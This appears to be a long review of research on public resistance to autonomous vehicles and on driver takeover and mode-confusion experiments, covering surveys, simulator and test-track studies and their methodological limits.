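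Psychologists use the term "reactance" for resistance to a felt threat to one's freedom. A driver who thinks automation works well might still dislike it because she expects someone to impose it on her. *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Acceptance* (Angersbach, Fricke and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 452 people and statistically modeled how their attitudes were related. Reactance was among the main predictors of acceptance, along with trust, expected usefulness and the views of other people. Expected enjoyment of the car and the effort of learning to use it seemed less relevant.

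A survey of this kind cannot show that reactance comes first. Someone who distrusts driverless cars for other reasons will probably resent being pushed towards them, which would produce the same association. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling a random half of the participants that manual driving will remain legal and the other half that a ban is under discussion, then comparing how willing each group is to ride in a driverless car.

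### The ordinary car as a reference point

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. It comes from prospect theory, an account of risky choice in which people judge outcomes against a reference point. For most drivers, that would be the car they already own. Liang, Qian and colleagues, in *The Effects of Risk Preferences on Consumers’ Reference-Dependent Choices for Autonomous Vehicles*, write the value of an outcome *x*, measured from the reference point, as

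*v*(*x*) = *x*^σ for a gain, and *v*(*x*) = −γ(−*x*)^σ for a loss

where σ sets how quickly extra gains or losses stop mattering and γ sets how much more losses count. As an invented example, take σ = 1 and γ = 2. A driverless car gives its owner free time worth 1,000 yuan a month and costs 600 yuan a month more to run. Plain arithmetic leaves her 400 yuan better off, but she feels a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 1,200, so she keeps her old car.

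According to the same theory, people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Liang and colleagues use a version in which a probability *p* feels like exp(−(−ln *p*)^α). If α is 0.7, a one-in-1,000 chance of a malfunction feels like about 2%. Malfunction was the most common worry at every level of automation in the AAA Foundation's series.

Liang and colleagues measured these tendencies with a lottery experiment, then asked people in five Chinese cities to choose between an ordinary private car, a private driverless car and a shared one. People who tolerated risk tended to prefer the driverless options. Losses, such as a higher purchase price or running cost, affected choices more than gains, such as a shorter trip from the car to the final destination. Buyers of a private driverless car would pay 28,880 yuan (roughly $4,000) to be free from liability in a crash and 30,710 yuan for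 better data security.

These choices were hypothetical, and the valuations cover money, time, liability and data. They support loss aversion as an explanation of how people shop for driverless cars. People may also experience giving up control of the car as a loss, but that is an extrapolation.

People may also resist giving up control simply out of habit. In *The role of psychological factors on the choice of different driving controls*, Karami, Karami and Mehdizadeh (2022) asked 595 car users to choose between manual, partly automated and highly automated driving. People with stronger driving habits were less likely to choose high automation, and habit mattered more than beliefs about what the technology would do. A one-unit rise in worry reduced the use of high automation by 5.5% and increased manual driving by 4.5%. However, the sample was not especially resistant to automation. Up to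 55% preferred high automation and another 30% preferred partial automation. Because people reported their habits and preferences at the same time, a third factor, such as having no alternative to driving where they live, could explain both.

Some people resist giving up control because they like driving. In a survey by the law firm Kennedys, *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars*, one reason people gave for refusing driverless cars was that they did not want computers driving for them. It is hard to test how much enjoyment matters, because some measures of acceptance already include it. The scale that Weigl and colleagues used contains the statement "I enjoy driving a car" and lowers the acceptance score of anyone who agrees. If a study using this scale found that keen drivers were less accepting, the result would partly reflect how the scale is scored.

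### Jobs and inequality

People can also object to driverless cars on behalf of others. In YouGov's eight-country study, more than 60% of Britons expected the cars to harm employment. Behram Wali of the University of California San Diego led an American study that analysed answers from 4,631 members of Pew's panel. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* reports that about 85% expected job losses. Some 46% thought widespread use would widen the income gap, while 6% thought it would narrow it. The study also found that 62% would probably or definitely not want to ride in a driverless vehicle.

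Wali argues that willingness to adopt the cars is directly tied to these fears. But people with more education, income and awareness of the technology were both more willing to ride and more likely to expect harm to jobs and equality. Lower-income and rural respondents were less willing to ride and were also strongly concerned about the economy. If the fears alone made people refuse, the best-informed group should have been the least willing. More likely, many people judge whether they would ride separately from what the technology will do to the country.

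Better engineering will not remove the objection that robotaxis compete with taxi drivers, because a robotaxi that never crashes is a stronger competitor than one that sometimes does.

### Algorithm aversion

Surveys record what people say about machines that most of them have never used, whereas Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) studied what people did after seeing a machine make mistakes. In several of their experiments, participants used admissions data to forecast how well individual business students had done. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes. Participants first saw how well the model did, how well a human forecaster did, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's.

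People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it outperform the human. Its forecasts were imperfect but better than the human's, and participants lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) reports a second set of experiments by the same researchers, in which some participants could adjust the model's forecasts of students' test scores. These participants were much more likely to choose the model. How far they could adjust the forecasts made little difference, so they seemed to care more about having some say in the result than about how much.

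The rise in fear after the Uber crash resembles the first finding, and the widespread wish for an override resembles the second. But a bad forecast happens every few rounds and costs a participant part of a bonus, whereas a driving error is rare and can kill someone. A small adjustment to a forecast also does little damage. An override in a car is useful only if the person using it is paying attention and can drive well, and according to the theories, automation is likely to weaken both abilities. Keeping the steering wheel to reassure buyers may therefore make them more willing to accept the car without making it safer.

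### Does riding reduce resistance?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable riding in one than people who have not. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of non-riders. Batur and Pendyala also counted people who were somewhat comfortable, and found that 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders were comfortable. They describe experience as the strongest predictor of comfort. According to Marketplace, 83% of riders in Cox's survey said their view had improved after a ride.

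Alternatively, people who are already comfortable may be more likely to ride. Pew's figures are compatible with riding having no effect on comfort. Out of 1,000 adults, about 50 have ridden, and 20 of them are very comfortable. Of the 930 who have not, about 47 are very comfortable. If everyone held these views beforehand, then 20 of the 67 very comfortable adults (30%) went for a ride, compared with 30 of the other 913 (about 3%). Selection alone would explain the whole difference if very comfortable adults were nine times as likely to ride.

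That ratio is plausible. Batur and Pendyala found that people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as people aged 65 and over (12.8% against 1.1%). Men were more than twice as likely as women, and people with graduate degrees about six times as likely as those with some college education. These groups are also more comfortable with the technology in general.

Cox's 83% is better evidence of change because it concerns the same people before and after. But it relies on riders' memories of their earlier views, and it doesn't show how people who would never have booked a ride would react to one. Comparisons between cities are also inconclusive. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) reports that people are more accepting in cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates, but Waymo chose those cities, and their residents may have been more accepting before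 it arrived.

A randomised trial could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would recruit people who had never ridden, measure their comfort, and offer a random half of them free rides. Suppose 40% of that half accept, and six months later 28% of the whole half are comfortable, compared with 20% of the people who received no offer. The offer raised the share who were comfortable by eight percentage points. If it worked only by getting people into the cars, the rides raised that share by 8 ÷ 0.4, or 20 points, among those who accepted. Researchers would need to compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, because comparing riders with non-riders would bring back the selection problem. For whole cities, they could survey residents before a service opens and track them alongside residents of similar cities that get it later.

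Riders in Batur and Pendyala's survey were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-run transport, but just as likely to want manual control and a say for their community. This suggests that even if riding builds trust, it may not make people more willing to give up the override.

### Reasonable caution or bias

People have good reason to be wary of a new machine that can kill them, especially when its maker is the main source of information about its safety. Early test fleets had driven too few miles for anyone to know their rate of fatal crashes, so a death was evidence about the risk, and it was reasonable for people to lose some confidence.

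People's worries also seem well reasoned in places. IO+'s *61 percent are not yet ready to use a self-driving car* (2026) reports that Dutch drivers had more confidence in automated driving on motorways than in busy cities, where traffic is harder to automate. Some resistance depends on regulation. In an American poll, 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which published these results in *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), commissioned the poll while lobbying for such requirements, so the choice of questions may have favoured its position.

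The argument that this resistance reflects bias starts with how people judge their own driving. *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) reports that 73% of more than 1,000 British drivers would trust their own judgement over the car's. Some of them are surely right, but the figure includes poor drivers as well as good ones. In a survey by the American insurer Nationwide, *U.S. Roads Feel Less Predictable as Driving Behavior Worsens* (2026), most drivers rated their own driving highly and many thought everyone else's was getting worse. Yet 40% of parents would trust an autonomous vehicle over their teenager in some situations. People seem more willing to trust the technology when the alternative is someone else driving.

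Taxis offer a cleaner comparison because the passenger doesn't control the car either way. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 British adults to choose between taxis of equal cost and convenience, and 85% picked the one with a human driver, while 6% picked the driverless one. Loss of personal control cannot explain that preference. Passengers may think a human driver is safer, like the company, want help with their bags or wish to protect the driver's job. Of these reasons, only the first could be a mistake about risk. Many Americans also remained distrustful when asked to imagine completely safe robotaxis, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*.

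Familiarity probably plays a part as well. Kennedys found only 31% of British respondents comfortable with the idea of autonomous trains, although London's Victoria line has used the technology since the 1960s. Its daily passengers probably don't think of it as automated.

Whether resistance is caution or bias depends partly on when people express it. Wariness was easy to defend in 2018, when driverless cars had almost no safety record. By 2026, fleets in regular service had safety records, and people who apply the same standard to human and machine drivers should be revising their views as those records grow, whether the results are good or bad. The polls do not show whether people know what those records contain. In Cox's survey, 64% of those who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. They may want a margin for uncertainty, which would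 shrink as evidence accumulated, or they may hold machines to a permanently higher standard. Showing people the same verified crash figures, labeled as either a human's or a machine's, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### From wariness to overreliance

In the Dutch survey of 1,038 drivers, 61% said they would not currently want to use a self-driving car, and 86% feared that people would become less alert as cars did more of the driving. Studies of Level 2 systems on real roads do find that drivers become less attentive as they use the systems more.

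The two findings may concern different people. Buyers of automated cars probably come from the willing minority, so the drivers who stop watching the road may never have been wary. The findings also concern different machines, because polls mostly ask about cars with no driver, and a person who would refuse a robotaxi may happily let a motorway assistant steer. Individuals may also change, starting out nervous and relaxing after some months without trouble. Each possibility calls for a different response. Warnings at the time of sale might suit buyers who are overconfident from the start, but they would do little for those who relax later.

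Researchers rarely measure wariness and later overreliance in the same people, so it is not yet clear which of these accounts is right. A suitable study would ask buyers how wary they are before they collect their cars, record where they look while the system is steering, and repeat both measurements over the following year.

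## Experiments on taking back control

Researchers have staged takeovers from automated driving hundreds of times, mostly in simulators, to measure how well people take back control, which a questionnaire about their attitudes cannot show. Most people respond to an urgent takeover request within a few seconds, but they need longer to understand the traffic around them, and a minority respond far more slowly than average. When a system fails without issuing a takeover request, some drivers see the hazard and still do not act in time.

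### A standard takeover experiment

In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) followed the usual procedure with 38 drivers in a simulator. Each participant drove by hand for two minutes to get used to the controls, and then the simulator took over the steering and speed. Depending on the drive, participants had nothing else to do, held a conversation, or did a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

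When the car reached a set point on the road, a recorded voice asked the participant to take control. The hazard ahead was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there or a crashed car in the left lane. The participant braked, steered or changed lanes. The car then came to a safe stop, and the participant rated how demanding the episode had been. Each participant went through all six combinations of hazard and task.

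Other experiments use more absorbing tasks, such as reading or playing a game on a tablet, and vary how much warning drivers get. In *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, participants had 45 seconds to take over when the car was nearing the end of its automated section, but only eight seconds when its sensors failed.

Researchers can time when the driver looks at the road, touches the wheel and first steers or brakes on purpose. They also judge the quality of the driving that follows by how sharply the driver brakes, the car's position in its lane or the shortest time to collision. Time to collision is how long it would take two vehicles to hit each other if both kept their present speed and course. A longer time usually means a safer manoeuvre, but a driver can also achieve it by braking hard enough to alarm the people in the car.

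Even takeover time depends on how researchers measure it. Many measure the time until the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Azimi and colleagues used thresholds of one degree and 1%. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), a test-track experiment, measured the time until drivers switched the automation off, which required holding down two buttons for 0.6 seconds. Differences of a few tenths of a second between experiments therefore mean little.

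### Hands on the wheel and understanding the scene

A driver can grip the wheel before knowing what is on the road. A study for the RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity, shows how large the gap between these two steps can be. In *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?*, Burnett, Large and Salanitri (2019) had 49 people make the same half-hour simulated commute on five consecutive days. The car drove itself at Level 3 on a dual carriageway for about 20 minutes of each trip. Participants knew that they might have to take over with some notice, and they could bring anything they liked to pass the time.

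More than 80% of participants used a smartphone. Others read books or worked on laptops, and at least one fell asleep. Participants spent about 70% of the automated drive looking away from the road on Monday and more than 80% by Friday.

The car gave 60 seconds' notice before each routine handover. On Monday, drivers took an average of seven seconds to look at the road and 16 seconds to put both hands on the wheel. By Friday they looked up after four seconds, but they had become more relaxed about preparing to drive and took 20 seconds to get their hands in place. The number of drivers looking at the road when control passed to them rose from 22 of 49 on Monday to 39 on Friday, when about one in five was still looking elsewhere.

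On Thursday the car entered thick fog and gave drivers only ten seconds' notice to take over. Drivers held their lane more steadily in the ten seconds after this emergency handover than after the routine handovers earlier in the week. Burnett and colleagues suspect that the urgent alarm made the drivers more alert. The drivers' steering was still less steady than when they had driven by hand earlier that day.

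However, most of these drivers did not check both mirrors. Among those the car only told to take control, none checked the right-hand mirror and fewer than 4% checked the left. Even among those it prompted to look for hazards, only 36% checked both. Most of the drivers could keep the car on the road but would not have known whether another vehicle was beside them. The fog scenario had little nearby traffic and required no lane change, so it did not test whether not knowing this was dangerous.

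Hand movements are also a poor measure of how hard a takeover is. Earlier experiments found that the time people need to get physically ready hardly changes between situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex. The first deliberate steering or braking is a better measure, since it usually reflects a decision. But drivers can still act before they understand the scene, for example by braking when an alarm sounds and only then looking for the cause.

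### How long takeovers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), from Delft University of Technology, is the broadest recent summary. It reviews 100 articles, six of them earlier reviews. For the overall range of takeover times, it relies on Zhang and colleagues' 2019 analysis of 129 studies rather than pooling the results again. Mean takeover times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the average of the means was 2.72 seconds.

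These are averages for groups of drivers, so individuals varied even more. In an influential 2017 simulator experiment, Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers to take over when there was no emergency, and individual drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

A car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 91 metres in 2.72 seconds and 333 metres in ten seconds. If a stationary lorry prompts the takeover request, the sensors must recognise the lorry from 333 metres away to give the driver ten seconds.

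Traffic is one of the clearer influences on how long drivers take to take back control. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no distracting task took 2.58 seconds on an empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Tasks that occupy the hands or demand more thought tend to cause longer delays.

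The evidence on the effect of age is conflicting. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between younger and older drivers, while Li and colleagues found that older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. Drivers in Li's experiment were reading and had plenty of time to respond, whereas those in Körber's were not reading and faced an urgent hazard. Older drivers may be slower to leave a visual task, or may choose to use more of the available time, but the two experiments do not show which explanation is right.

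People also respond faster when a situation is urgent, so the same driver's takeover time can vary. In one experiment, drivers took over in an average of 2.07 seconds when they had three seconds to do so, and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. A fast takeover may therefore show only that the driver had little time. Drivers with very little time tend to overreact and often drive worse afterward.

Azimi and colleagues concluded that the type of hazard mattered more than the distracting task. They measured the interval from a driver's first input, when takeover time ends, until the car had stopped or passed the hazard. With no distracting task, this interval averaged 15.1 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crashed car. Neither distracting task changed the pedestrian average by as much as half a second.

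That result does not show that distraction is harmless. Both tasks left the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands free, unlike a phone or a laptop. The measurement excluded any delay in noticing the request or starting to act, because it began afterwards. The margin of error was about two seconds either way, so a considerable effect could have gone unnoticed. A pedestrian who stops in the road may also take longer to get past than a crashed car in one lane, however ready the driver is.

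Participants also rated the memory task as less mentally demanding than having nothing to do. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a rare event itself takes effort, or that people put the task aside and watched the road. If the second explanation is right, drivers were attentive with or without the task.

### How much time a driver needs

If a manufacturer set the time budget at the average takeover time, a large share of drivers would not take over in time. Takeover times are right-skewed. Most fall close together at the fast end, and a long tail of slow responses raises the mean.

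Suppose takeover times follow a right-skewed lognormal distribution with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of half that, a ratio common in these experiments. Half of drivers then respond within 2.43 seconds, but one in 100 takes longer than 7.3 seconds. The last column of the table assumes that a driver needs three seconds after the first input to finish steering or braking.

| Time budget | Distance at 120 km/h | Drivers who have not acted when it ends | Drivers who act too late to finish |
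|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | 91 m | 41% | 100% |
| 5 s | 167 m | 6% | 66% |
| 7 s | 233 m | 1.3% | 15% |
| 10 s | 333 m | 0.1% | 1.3% |

With a time budget equal to the mean, 41% of drivers would not have begun to act, and nobody would have time to finish. With ten seconds, only 1.3% of takeovers would be late, but a large fleet might issue a million requests a year, which would mean 13,000 late takeovers. The table also somewhat understates the share of late takeovers for the longer budgets, because its figures are based on the assumption that people with more time respond as quickly as people with less. Not all of these late takeovers would end in a crash, since a Level 3 car must try to stop safely if its driver does not respond.

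Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time budget into two parts:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. Across the comparable experiments, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended time budgets left a further 6.00 seconds. The total is 8.65 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 288 metres.

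In eight of the 11 experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, researchers recommended the longest time budget they had tried, or a longer one. An experiment that compares four seconds with seven can show that seven is better without showing that it is enough.

Liang and colleagues propose that the relation between time budget and outcome looks like an upside-down U. With too little time, drivers panic or crash. Outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, then decline gently once the budget becomes needlessly long. The outcome includes safety, comfort and efficiency, and they expect most of the later decline to be in comfort and efficiency. A driver may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, which would be dangerous.

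The rising side of this curve has good support, but the falling side is mostly conjecture because few researchers have tried time budgets longer than 15 seconds. One team tried up to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, while another found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues put no numbers on the curve and present it as a sketch for others to test.

The RAC Foundation study offers a little evidence about long warnings. When given 60 seconds' warning, 14 of the 49 drivers on Monday and 17 on Friday carried on with what they were doing or packed it away. The number who took more than a minute to put their hands on the wheel rose from two to four. Three of those four had a countdown on the screen, which they may have used to judge how long they could wait.

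No single time budget will suit every driver and road. One pair of researchers found that seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues favour a budget that the car adjusts to its driver and surroundings. The car would then have to predict takeover time before issuing the request. A prediction that is right on average would still give the slowest drivers too little time unless the budget included a large enough buffer.

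### Failures without a request

All of these times are measured from a takeover request. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Awareness to Intent* that the system issues no request in a silent failure, because it is driving on incorrect information about the road.

A takeover request alerts the driver to a problem and signals that she must act. In a silent failure, she must notice the hazard herself and then judge that the car will not respond to it. This judgment is hard because a car that is about to brake looks much like one that is not, and waiting to find out uses up the time she needs to avoid a collision. Since experiments on silent failures have no takeover request to measure from, researchers time responses from the appearance of the hazard or count back from the moment of impact.

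Researchers stage these failures in several ways. For *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a team drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla on a winding country road and used their recorded paths and warnings to program a simulated car that strayed into the oncoming lane. Wang and colleagues tested 48 drivers on six failures, three with hazards that were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Hidden hazards are harder for a supervising driver, who must anticipate them from clues that the automation may also have missed.

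*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments that researchers at Volvo Cars ran with 106 drivers on a test track near Gothenburg. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable Level 2 system for 30 minutes while following another car. That car then swerved aside to reveal an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish in the lane. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

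Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the video of all 76 drives. They reserve the term "silent failure" for a system that is not working as intended, and do not apply it to this event because the researchers had told drivers beforehand that the system might not handle objects in the lane. The two look the same to the driver, since in both cases the car does nothing and gives no warning.

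Drivers could first see the object from 206 metres away, before the car in front hid it again. When that car swerved, the object was about 60 metres ahead. At the maximum speed of 70 km/h, the driver's car would reach it in about three seconds. A car braking hard on a dry road, at 8 m/s², needs about 24 metres to stop from that speed, so the driver had a little under two seconds to start braking.

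Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no detectable difference to how many crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed (30%), as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%). The drivers who had to hold it did not steer earlier. A third of those who crashed did not have a hand on the wheel by the time of impact, about half had not begun to steer, and none had braked.

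Drivers seem to have crashed because they expected the car to act. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the situation, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 who reported low trust. Both groups first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but the high-trust drivers waited longer for the car to respond. They typically began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. In a questionnaire, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, despite the instructions.

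These answers came after the event, so the crash may have influenced them. Someone who has just hit an object while waiting for the car to brake will naturally say they trusted it to. The early surprise and late steering are firmer evidence because they were coded from video, although by a single researcher.

An earlier experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared drivers using adaptive cruise control with drivers using ordinary cruise control, which does not slow for traffic. When the car ahead braked and the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than the other drivers. Both groups had their feet off the pedals beforehand, but only the adaptive cruise control users had reason to expect the car to slow by itself.

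Trust of this kind can develop quickly. In *Do you trust me?*, most participants who had spent a couple of hours with an automated car on public roads did not intervene when it made a sudden evasive manoeuvre. This was harmless because the car avoided the hazard, but each such success gives the driver another reason to wait the next time, when the system may not have detected a hazard.

Requested takeovers on a similar track went much better. In Pipkorn and colleagues' 2022 experiment, 17 Volvo employees played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself behind another vehicle. The takeover request came five to seven seconds before that vehicle moved aside to reveal a narrow path between traffic cones, and nine to 11 seconds before the car reached the first cone. Drivers took an average of 2.9 seconds to switch off the automation after a short automated drive and 3.5 seconds after a longer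 one. None of them crashed, and they began steering in response to the cones no later than when driving manually.

The average after the longer drive was slower partly because four people let go of the buttons too soon and had to try again. Without those four people, the average was 3.1 seconds.

The contrast with the 28% crash rate suggests that a timely request helps a great deal, even when drivers have been looking at a screen. However, the later group had rehearsed the cones and faced an easier manoeuvre, so the comparison is not controlled. With only 17 drivers, a true crash rate of 16% would produce no crashes about one time in 20. A better test would stage the same unexpected obstacle for everyone and warn a randomly chosen half of the drivers.

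### From the laboratory to the road

Participants in simulator studies know that a crash can't hurt them, so some may keep reading for longer than they would in a moving car. Burnett and colleagues suspect this is why a few of their drivers took the wheel only after the car had handed over control. Most simulators also fail to reproduce the forces drivers feel when steering and braking, which makes their movements after a takeover less realistic.

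Expecting something to happen probably biases the results the other way. People who volunteer for a driving experiment assume that it will include an event, and many learn and practise the takeover procedure beforehand. In the RAC Foundation study, Monday's handover visibly startled 26 of the 49 drivers, and Friday's startled six. An owner whose car makes an urgent request once a year may react more like the drivers did on Monday. Since the lack of danger and the expectation of an event may bias the results in opposite directions, researchers cannot correct a simulator's takeover times by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Comparisons within one experiment, such as light against heavy traffic, are more reliable because both groups share the same artificial conditions.

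Test tracks restore the motion and some of the risk, but for ethical reasons the obstacles have to be soft or small. The automation is also often faked. In the Volvo experiments, a person in the back seat secretly drove the car, a technique researchers call "Wizard of Oz". It lets them test systems that do not yet exist, but a human cannot repeat a manoeuvre as precisely as a machine.

The participants are rarely typical motorists either. Drivers in the RAC Foundation's study were mainly university staff and postgraduates, with an average age of 32, and those in Azimi and colleagues' study had an average age of 28. Few of these experiments keep people in an automated car for more than an hour at a time, so they provide little evidence about drivers who have used one for years.

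Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, with company averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds from the wider literature. But these takeovers come largely from manufacturers' test drivers, whose job is to watch the road and step in. Their times show how fast a trained and attentive person can respond, and are a poor guide to how fast an owner would respond after 20 minutes of reading email. Takeovers recorded in ordinary driving are a better guide, provided the sample includes drivers who were looking away.

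## Studies of mode confusion

Most takeover experiments give the driver one automated mode, and an alarm or a visible hazard marks its end. Production cars often have several modes, and a touch on a pedal can switch between them. An alert driver with her eyes on the road may still do the wrong thing because she misunderstands what the car is doing. Researchers have recorded this mistake in surveys, road trials and vehicle tests, but they do not know how often it leads to a crash.

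### From cockpits to cars

Research on mode confusion in cars draws on studies of airline pilots. In *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argued that a machine with many modes lets its operator choose the best one for each situation, but also requires the operator to know more about the machine and keep track of which mode is on.

They had published an earlier version of the argument in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), along with an experiment in which 20 airline pilots flew a simulated trip. During an aborted take-off, the pilots needed to switch off the autothrottle to regain full manual control. Thirteen did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling engine power and left it on. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said he was just following standard procedure.

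Modes can also change without anyone intending it. In one crash that Sarter and Woods describe, a pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had set earlier. Because of that timing, his selection also triggered a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

Sarter and Woods traced such errors to operators misunderstanding how the modes work and to displays that make the active mode hard to follow. Much of the research on cars tries to separate these causes, because a clearer display may not correct a misunderstanding. The machine's design always contributes. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, in *Behind Human Error*, points out that losing track of the mode leads to an error only if the machine responds differently to the same input in different modes.

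A driver may believe that a system is on when it is off. This happened to a 51-year-old man in a Tesla trial by Wilson and colleagues, summarised in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025). He noticed he was having to steer, and only then saw that the blue automation symbol was missing from the dashboard. A driver may also believe that Level 3 is active when the car is in Level 2, and stop watching the road. Either mistake can begin when the driver misses a change of mode.

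Some researchers also apply the term "mode confusion" to drivers who know which mode is on but misunderstand their duties in it. This makes it hard to compare the number of cases between studies.

### The same action in two cars

Two Level 2 cars can both have adaptive cruise control and lane centring, which steers. If the driver brakes briefly or turns the wheel to move towards one side of the lane while both systems are on, what happens to the steering support can differ between the cars.

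| Driver's action | Car | What is on afterwards | Possible false belief | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | A: steering support stays on | Lane centring only | Cruise control is still on | The car does not slow for traffic |
| Brakes | B: steering support switches off | Nothing | Lane centring is still on | The car drifts out of its lane |
| Steers within the lane | A: steering support stays on | Both systems | Lane centring is off | The wheel moves unexpectedly |
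| Steers within the lane | B: steering support switches off | Cruise control only | Lane centring is still on | The car drifts out of its lane |

After braking in Car A, the driver can still feel the wheel making small corrections, so she may wrongly believe the whole system is working. In Car B, she might move over to give a lorry more room and then relax her grip, wrongly expecting the car to return to the middle of the lane. Even a careful driver could make either mistake after learning to drive with one design and then hiring a car with the other.

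Real cars differ in which functions switch off when the driver intervenes. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, compared the owner's manuals of models from nine brands, dated 2021 to 2023. Braking switched off adaptive cruise control in all nine, but steering support in only five. Turning the wheel switched off steering support in five and cruise control in none.

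### What drivers expect

Kim and her colleagues at Delft University of Technology also asked 838 licensed drivers, mostly American and British, what they would expect after intervening in an automated car. For each type of intervention, respondents said whether they or the car would then mainly control the steering, distance and speed, and whether they would keep their hands on the wheel.

| Action | Level | Driver steers | Driver controls speed | Hands on the wheel |
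|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 2 | 77% | 87% | over 99% |
| Brakes | 3 | 52% | 83% | 66% |
| Turns the wheel | 2 | 94% | 46% | over 99% |
| Turns the wheel | 3 | 85% | 43% | 77% |
| Accelerates | 2 | 44% | 86% | over 99% |
| Accelerates | 3 | 41% | 82% | 60% |
| Receives a takeover request | 3 | over 90% | over 90% | 95% |

Nearly all respondents understood what a takeover request meant. They disagreed much more about what would happen after their own actions, though few chose "I don't know". At Level 2, 46% thought they would be controlling the speed after they turned the wheel, which was wrong for all nine brands. And 23% thought the car would still be steering after they braked, which was wrong for five of the nine.

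Expectations about Level 3 could be more dangerous. In the BMW that van der Ploeg and colleagues tested, braking while holding the wheel ends Level 3 and returns full control to the driver. But 48% of respondents thought the car would keep steering after they braked, and a third would not keep their hands on the wheel.

The survey is a limited measure of confusion. Respondents were imagining a car, and only 284 of them had ever used lane-keeping assistance. The question about who "mainly" steers is also ambiguous. Many lane-keeping systems only help a driver who is already steering, so someone could correctly answer "the driver" while the system was on.

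The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, avoided some of these problems by asking owners about their own cars. In *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), 1,260 regular users of a Level 2 system made by Tesla, General Motors, Ford or Nissan watched a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other, then said how their own system would respond.

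Ford's and Nissan's lane centring stayed on while the driver steered, a design known as cooperative steering. Tesla's and General Motors' switched off, and General Motors' could come back on only once the car was in the middle of its lane again. In all four groups, most owners thought their lane centring stayed on, and only a small minority thought it switched off completely. The similar answers suggest that many Ford and Nissan owners were right only because their cars happened to match a common assumption.

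If a system stops whenever the driver steers, a driver who does not know that it has stopped may let go of the wheel too soon. This is a problem for the argument that switching off prevents confusion by making it clear who is in control.

Owners were also confused about when they could take their hands off the wheel. The Tesla and Nissan systems in the survey required hands on the wheel, but 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or more. The General Motors and Ford systems did allow extended hands-free driving on some roads, but 59% of General Motors owners and 46% of Ford owners thought they did not. The owners surveyed probably knew more about their systems than most owners do, because Mueller and colleagues had excluded 1,491 applicants who could not find the relevant symbols in a picture of the dashboard.

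Cooperative steering may still affect what drivers do. Owners watched a video of a car overtaking a pickup and trailer that had been swerving in the next lane. Those with cooperative systems were 29% more likely than the others to say they would steer to one side of their lane, and 48% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel. The comparison accounted for how each group said it would steer without the system and how often it normally drove hands-free. But these were stated intentions, and Ford and Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla buyers in other ways.

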